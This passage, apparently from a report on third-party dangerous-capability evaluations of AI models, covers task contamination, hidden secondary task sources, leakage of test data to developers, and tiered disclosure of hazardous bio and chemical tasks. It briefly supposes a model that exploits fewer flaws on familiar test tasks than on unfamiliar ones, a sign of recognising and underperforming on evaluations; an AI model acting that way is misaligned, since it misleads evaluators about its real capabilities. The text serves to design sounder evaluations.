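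Drawing tasks from a new date window prevents a model from relying on memorised flaws, but the model can still recognise the type of task. A third party could take some tasks from a second, unannounced source and present them in a different format. If the model exploits 10% of flaws from the usual list and 40% of similar ones from the other source, the evaluator should investigate before accepting the lower figure. The gap could come from the model recognising the usual tasks or from a difference in difficulty, so the evaluator needs results from other models on both sets.

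Training that raises the score is less of a problem for a risk estimate. A model trained on thousands of flaws in open-source web applications is better at exploiting them, and an attacker can use that skill. The error comes from applying the score to other kinds of software.

Test runs can also leak the tasks, because the developer's computers process them. The EU code prohibits companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation, so the third party should retire tasks after use or expect later models to have been trained on them.

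### Tasks too dangerous to publish

For biological and chemical tests, the task list may be hazardous. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides information into three groups. Companies would publish their general methods, main findings and the study's limitations, share detailed methods with trusted networks, and disclose private datasets only in confidence. STREAM similarly lets an independent body, such as a government AI institute, see the sensitive details and confirm in the company's report that it has seen them.

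The evaluator can publish how many tasks it wrote, discarded and used, and why it discarded some. Before testing, it can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task list, which is a short code that anyone with the list can recompute but that doesn't reveal the tasks. A reviewer with clearance can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the evaluator did not change the tasks, although it is no evidence that they were well chosen.

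Having a third party draw the tasks is riskier here than it is for public software flaws, because more people would handle the material. The third party could reduce this risk by picking tasks by number, without seeing their contents, and giving the evaluator only the numbers. It could then guarantee that the draw was random, but someone with expertise and clearance would still have to judge the pool of tasks.

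Releasing a few examples helps readers judge the difficulty of a secret test. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes sharing the full set privately and publishing a small "semirandom" subset with transcripts. The subset cannot be fully random if the most dangerous tasks are removed first, and those may also be the hardest. In STREAM's example of a good answer, the evaluator handles this problem by publishing a question with its sensitive parts blacked out and reporting that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.
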